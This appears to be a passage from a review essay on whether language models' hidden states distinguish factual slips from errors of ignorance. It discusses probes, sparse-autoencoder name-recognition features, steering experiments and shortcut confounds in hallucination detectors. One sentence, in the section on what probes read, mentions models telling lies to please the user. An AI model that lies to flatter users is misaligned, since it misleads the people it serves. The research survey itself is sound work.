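The request for accuracy may not be what fixed the slips, either. It corrected 17% to 34% of the slips made under a prompt that already asked for accuracy, which suggests that almost any change to the prompt might work. The exact wording also matters more than the paper acknowledges. Mistral corrected about half of the slips that followed wrong examples, but only 16% to 18% when given a request with nearly the same meaning. Slips were still much easier to fix than errors of ignorance in every comparison.

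The researchers trained a linear classifier to distinguish correct answers, slips and errors of ignorance from the model's hidden state at the last token of the answer, using up to 1,000 examples of each. All three groups had the same kind of prompt, so the classifier couldn't succeed by recognising the prompt. It sorted 60% to 70% of the answers correctly when the prompt contained wrong examples and about 50% with the other prompts. Guessing would give about 33% in both cases. When the classifier only had to tell slips from errors of ignorance, its best accuracy was close to 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

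The hidden states carry some information about the difference between ignorance and slips, but not enough to classify a single answer with any confidence. It also isn't clear what that information is. Questions a model can't answer are probably about more obscure things, and Simhi and colleagues report no control for difficulty or for how well known a name is. A classifier could separate many errors of ignorance from the rest by obscurity alone.

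The comparison between slips and correct answers is less open to this objection, because the model had the facts in both groups. Different models slipped on different questions. Among questions that two models could both answer, only 10% to 36% of the slips made by either model were shared. The overlap should be larger if slips came mainly from questions that are tricky for all models. A classifier could predict slips from the question before the model had produced any answer, so it was probably detecting how weakly the model had stored the fact rather than the error itself.

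### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a more specific signal, whether a model recognises a name. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the other names.

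They then used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite a hidden state **x** as a sum of a few features out of many thousands:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_j a_j \mathbf{d}_j$$

Here **d**ⱼ is the fixed direction of feature *j*, *a*ⱼ is how active the feature is, and **b** is a constant. For each feature and each of the four types of name, the researchers subtracted the share of known names that activate the feature from the share of unknown names that do. A feature that responds to 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. To find a feature that worked for every type, they chose the one with the highest minimum score. They found a known-name feature in the same way. The best candidates were in the middle layers.

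The unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a nonexistent Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". It was also more active on songs released after the models' training data ended. This is a useful check because the release date, rather than the model's own mistakes, determines which songs count as unknown.

To test whether the features affect the model's behavior, the researchers used them to steer the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They asked 100 questions about unknown names and used ten random features for comparison. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could turn a refusal into an invented answer. The model had declined to answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist,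 but supplied an answer when this feature was strengthened.

The features also affect recall. Some attention heads move facts about a name to the position where the answer begins, and these heads attend less to unfamiliar names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made them attend less to familiar names too. This intervention gives much better evidence about mechanism than a probe can. However, the steering was about twice as large as the hidden state, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

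The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* describes a related circuit that Anthropic traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Refusal is the default in this circuit, and features for known names suppress it. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku answered that it had no record of such a person. When the researchers strengthened the features for known answers, it named a sport more or less at random.

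In both studies, name recognition helped determine whether the model answered or refused. The unfamiliar-name signal alone was enough to make Gemma 2 2B refuse a question about a famous basketball player, but it didn't stop Haiku from answering about Michael Jordan. Anthropic's interventions also had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity.

But a model can recognise a name without having learned the requested fact. Asked for a paper by a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous one by other people. Some of its known-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them led to a refusal. The model apparently recognised the researcher but had not learned any of their papers, so this was an error of ignorance with the internal signs of knowledge. The forum post gives a similar case from Gemma 2 2B, which, in Arabic, places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Steering the name features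 also works in that case, although the answer is false.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature that predicts errors before the answer starts, with an AUC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it activates on phrases about undisclosed or unexplained matters, such as a fire whose cause remains under investigation. But they compared correct answers with all wrong answers, excluding refusals, and did not separate slips from ignorance, so the result can't show whether the model represents the two differently.

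### Wrong answers that look like recall

The strongest contrary evidence concerns familiar names. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mostly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether the answer is true. A model that has often read about Barack Obama and Chicago may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", and the process is much the same as in correct recall. (The paper's example of the same association giving a correct answer is that Obama studied in Chicago. He taught there.)

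The researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 prompts of this kind and sorted the wrong answers by how much they depended on the name. They stopped the later tokens from attending to the name and measured how far the model's probabilities for the next word changed, from *P* to *Q*, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M_i = \frac{P_i + Q_i}{2}$$

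Suppose the probability of "Chicago" falls from 80% to 10% when the model can't use Obama's name. If all other words are treated as one alternative, the divergence is about 0.28. If the probability of "Portland" as the birthplace of the obscure Brenda Johnston falls only from 10% to 8%, the divergence is below 0.001. Cheang and colleagues called a wrong answer *associated* if its divergence exceeded the average for correct answers, and *unassociated* otherwise. Llama produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

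The table gives the AUC of several detectors that had to tell each type of error from correct answers by Llama.

| What the detector used | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

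In the last row, page views identify unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do, even though they involve no access to the model. Among the least-viewed subjects, 94% of the answers were unassociated errors, compared with 34% among the most-viewed. Most of a probe's performance on these errors could therefore come from detecting obscure names.

Page views don't help detect associated errors, but the best probe still reaches 0.69 on them. This is modest evidence that the probe detects something other than fame. It may be detecting a trace of the error, or it may have learned that some kinds of question, such as those about birthplaces, go wrong more often than others.

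Associated errors resemble correct recall partly because Cheang and colleagues classed an error as associated when it depended on attention to the name. They acknowledge this and point to two other interventions, in which they corrupted the hidden states at the name and at the last token. Both had about as much effect on associated errors as on correct answers.

After being trained to refuse, using 1,000 unassociated errors and 1,000 correct answers, Llama refused 82% of new questions from the unassociated group. It refused 28% of those from the associated group and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly, so the training didn't separate these two groups. When the training used associated errors instead, Llama refused only 33% of questions from the associated group.

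These results don't refute the hypothesis directly, because an associated error isn't necessarily a slip. "Chicago" was a slip if some other prompt makes the model answer "Honolulu"; otherwise, the model lacks one fact about a man who appears often in its training data. Cheang and colleagues took one answer per question, so their data can't distinguish these cases, and Simhi and colleagues didn't measure dependence on the name. The results do weaken the inference from a familiar-looking hidden state to the presence of the fact.

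### What a probe may be reading

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that probes reached accuracies of at least 0.80 on three public benchmarks for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, while methods that compare repeated answers mostly stayed near chance. Two of the benchmarks are TruthfulQA and HaluEval. Marín had already detected many falsehoods on both from the text alone, so a probe could score well on these two without using information found only in the model's hidden states.

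In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The classifier's input was the output of a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters. Its AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six question sets. The classifier could exploit subjects on which Llama is weak, questions with only two possible answers, and questions whose reference list omits some correct answers.

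| ParaRel questions | Encoder that sees only the question | Probe on Llama's hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Same subjects in training and test | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Different subjects in training and test | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Seo and colleagues subtract the encoder's score from the probe's and attribute the difference, 6 and then 13 points, to information about the model itself. They conclude that probes use more of this information once the shortcuts are gone. But a probe has less room to improve on an encoder score of 0.83 than on one of 0.58. In both rows, the probe closes about a third of the gap between the encoder's score and a perfect score, which suggests a real but constant contribution. On new subjects, the probability Llama assigned to its answer when told to reply in one word scored 0.73, higher than the probe.

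Detectors can also rely on a shortcut cruder than subject matter, such as the type of task. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and texts written from structured data. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of the texts written from data, but in only about half of the others. A rule that flagged every text written from data had an AUC of 0.71, while ReDeEP, a leading detector based on the model's internals, had 0.73. Simple probes trained on RAGTruth and tested on another collection, SQuAD, had an AUC of about 0.51.

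Whether probes transfer depends on how similar the tasks are. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*) trained a probe for correctness on each of seven question sets and tested it on the other six. Probes transferred among three sets of general factual questions, but not to biology or arithmetic. The failure to transfer to arithmetic matters little here, because a model can get a sum wrong without lacking any fact. The failure on biology is a bigger problem, because a signal of missing knowledge should work for facts about proteins as well as for facts about footballers.

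The same study compared the directions the probes learned. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and pairs with more similar directions transferred better. A probe trained on six sets together didn't work well on the seventh.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports more encouraging results. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well among five types of true and false statement but failed on lies told to please the user. A probe trained on all the types at once did well on every one, so failed transfer doesn't rule out a common signal. Such a probe's success doesn't prove there is a single signal either, because Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven of their sets did about as well as one made by adding up the seven separate probes.

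*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that a probe trained on one model could detect invented content in other models' text, usually with an AUC within 0.02 to 0.04 of what it achieved on the model's own text. This result raises doubts about what the probe detects. It reads the hidden states of a model processing text that another model wrote, so it can't be detecting the state in which the other model made the mistake. It may be picking up names and details unfamiliar to both models.

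The studies differ in whether they checked for such shortcuts and whether they changed anything inside the model.

| Study | Check for difficulty, fame or task | Intervention inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Simhi and colleagues | None reported, but slips differed between models | None |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Songs newer than the training data | Steered features and removed one |
| Cheang and colleagues | Page views as a rival detector | Blocked attention, corrupted hidden states, retrained |
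| Seo and colleagues | Encoder that sees only the question, unseen subjects | None |
| Dubanowska and colleagues | Rule based on the task, another collection | None |
| Azizian and colleagues | Six other question sets | None |

Only Simhi and colleagues separated slips from ignorance, and their study has the weakest checks. The interventions by Ferrando and colleagues show that recognizing a name affects what a model does. None of these researchers has steered a model from a slip to an error of ignorance or back.

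### Slips that look like inventions

Even a clean internal division might not be the one that annotators draw between mistakes and inventions. Simhi and colleagues print examples of both kinds of error, with the labels from their knowledge test:

| Question | Correct answer | Model's answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who became the first chancellor of a united Germany in 1990? | Helmut Kohl | John F. Kennedy | Slip |
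| Who was Solomon's mother in the Old Testament? | Bathsheba | Mary | Slip |
| How many pipers are there in "The Twelve Days of Christmas"? | Eleven | 12 | Ignorance |
| Who was Manchester United's longest-serving captain? | Bryan Robson | Roy Keane | Ignorance |

The model had named Kohl every time before it saw the wrong examples, yet a reader who had to pick the inventions would surely start with Kennedy, who died in 1963. By the test, the model had no better answer than twelve pipers or Keane, although both resemble ordinary mistakes because twelve looks like a miscount by one and Keane did captain Manchester United. Annotators who judge by tone, as those for *Halluscoring 2026* did, would put all four answers in the same class because none is hedged.

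The labels are somewhat unreliable because the knowledge test requires an exact match with the reference answer. A model that always wrote "11 pipers" would count as ignorant if the reference list had only "Eleven".

Ignorance also doesn't always produce an error, because a lucky guess counts as correct even if the model was in the internal state that usually leads to an invention. Ferrando and colleagues allow for lucky guesses by requiring two correct facts before they count a name as known. None of these studies had people sort the wrong answers into mistakes and inventions and then compared those labels with the model's hidden states, so how often the labels match the internal difference is unknown.
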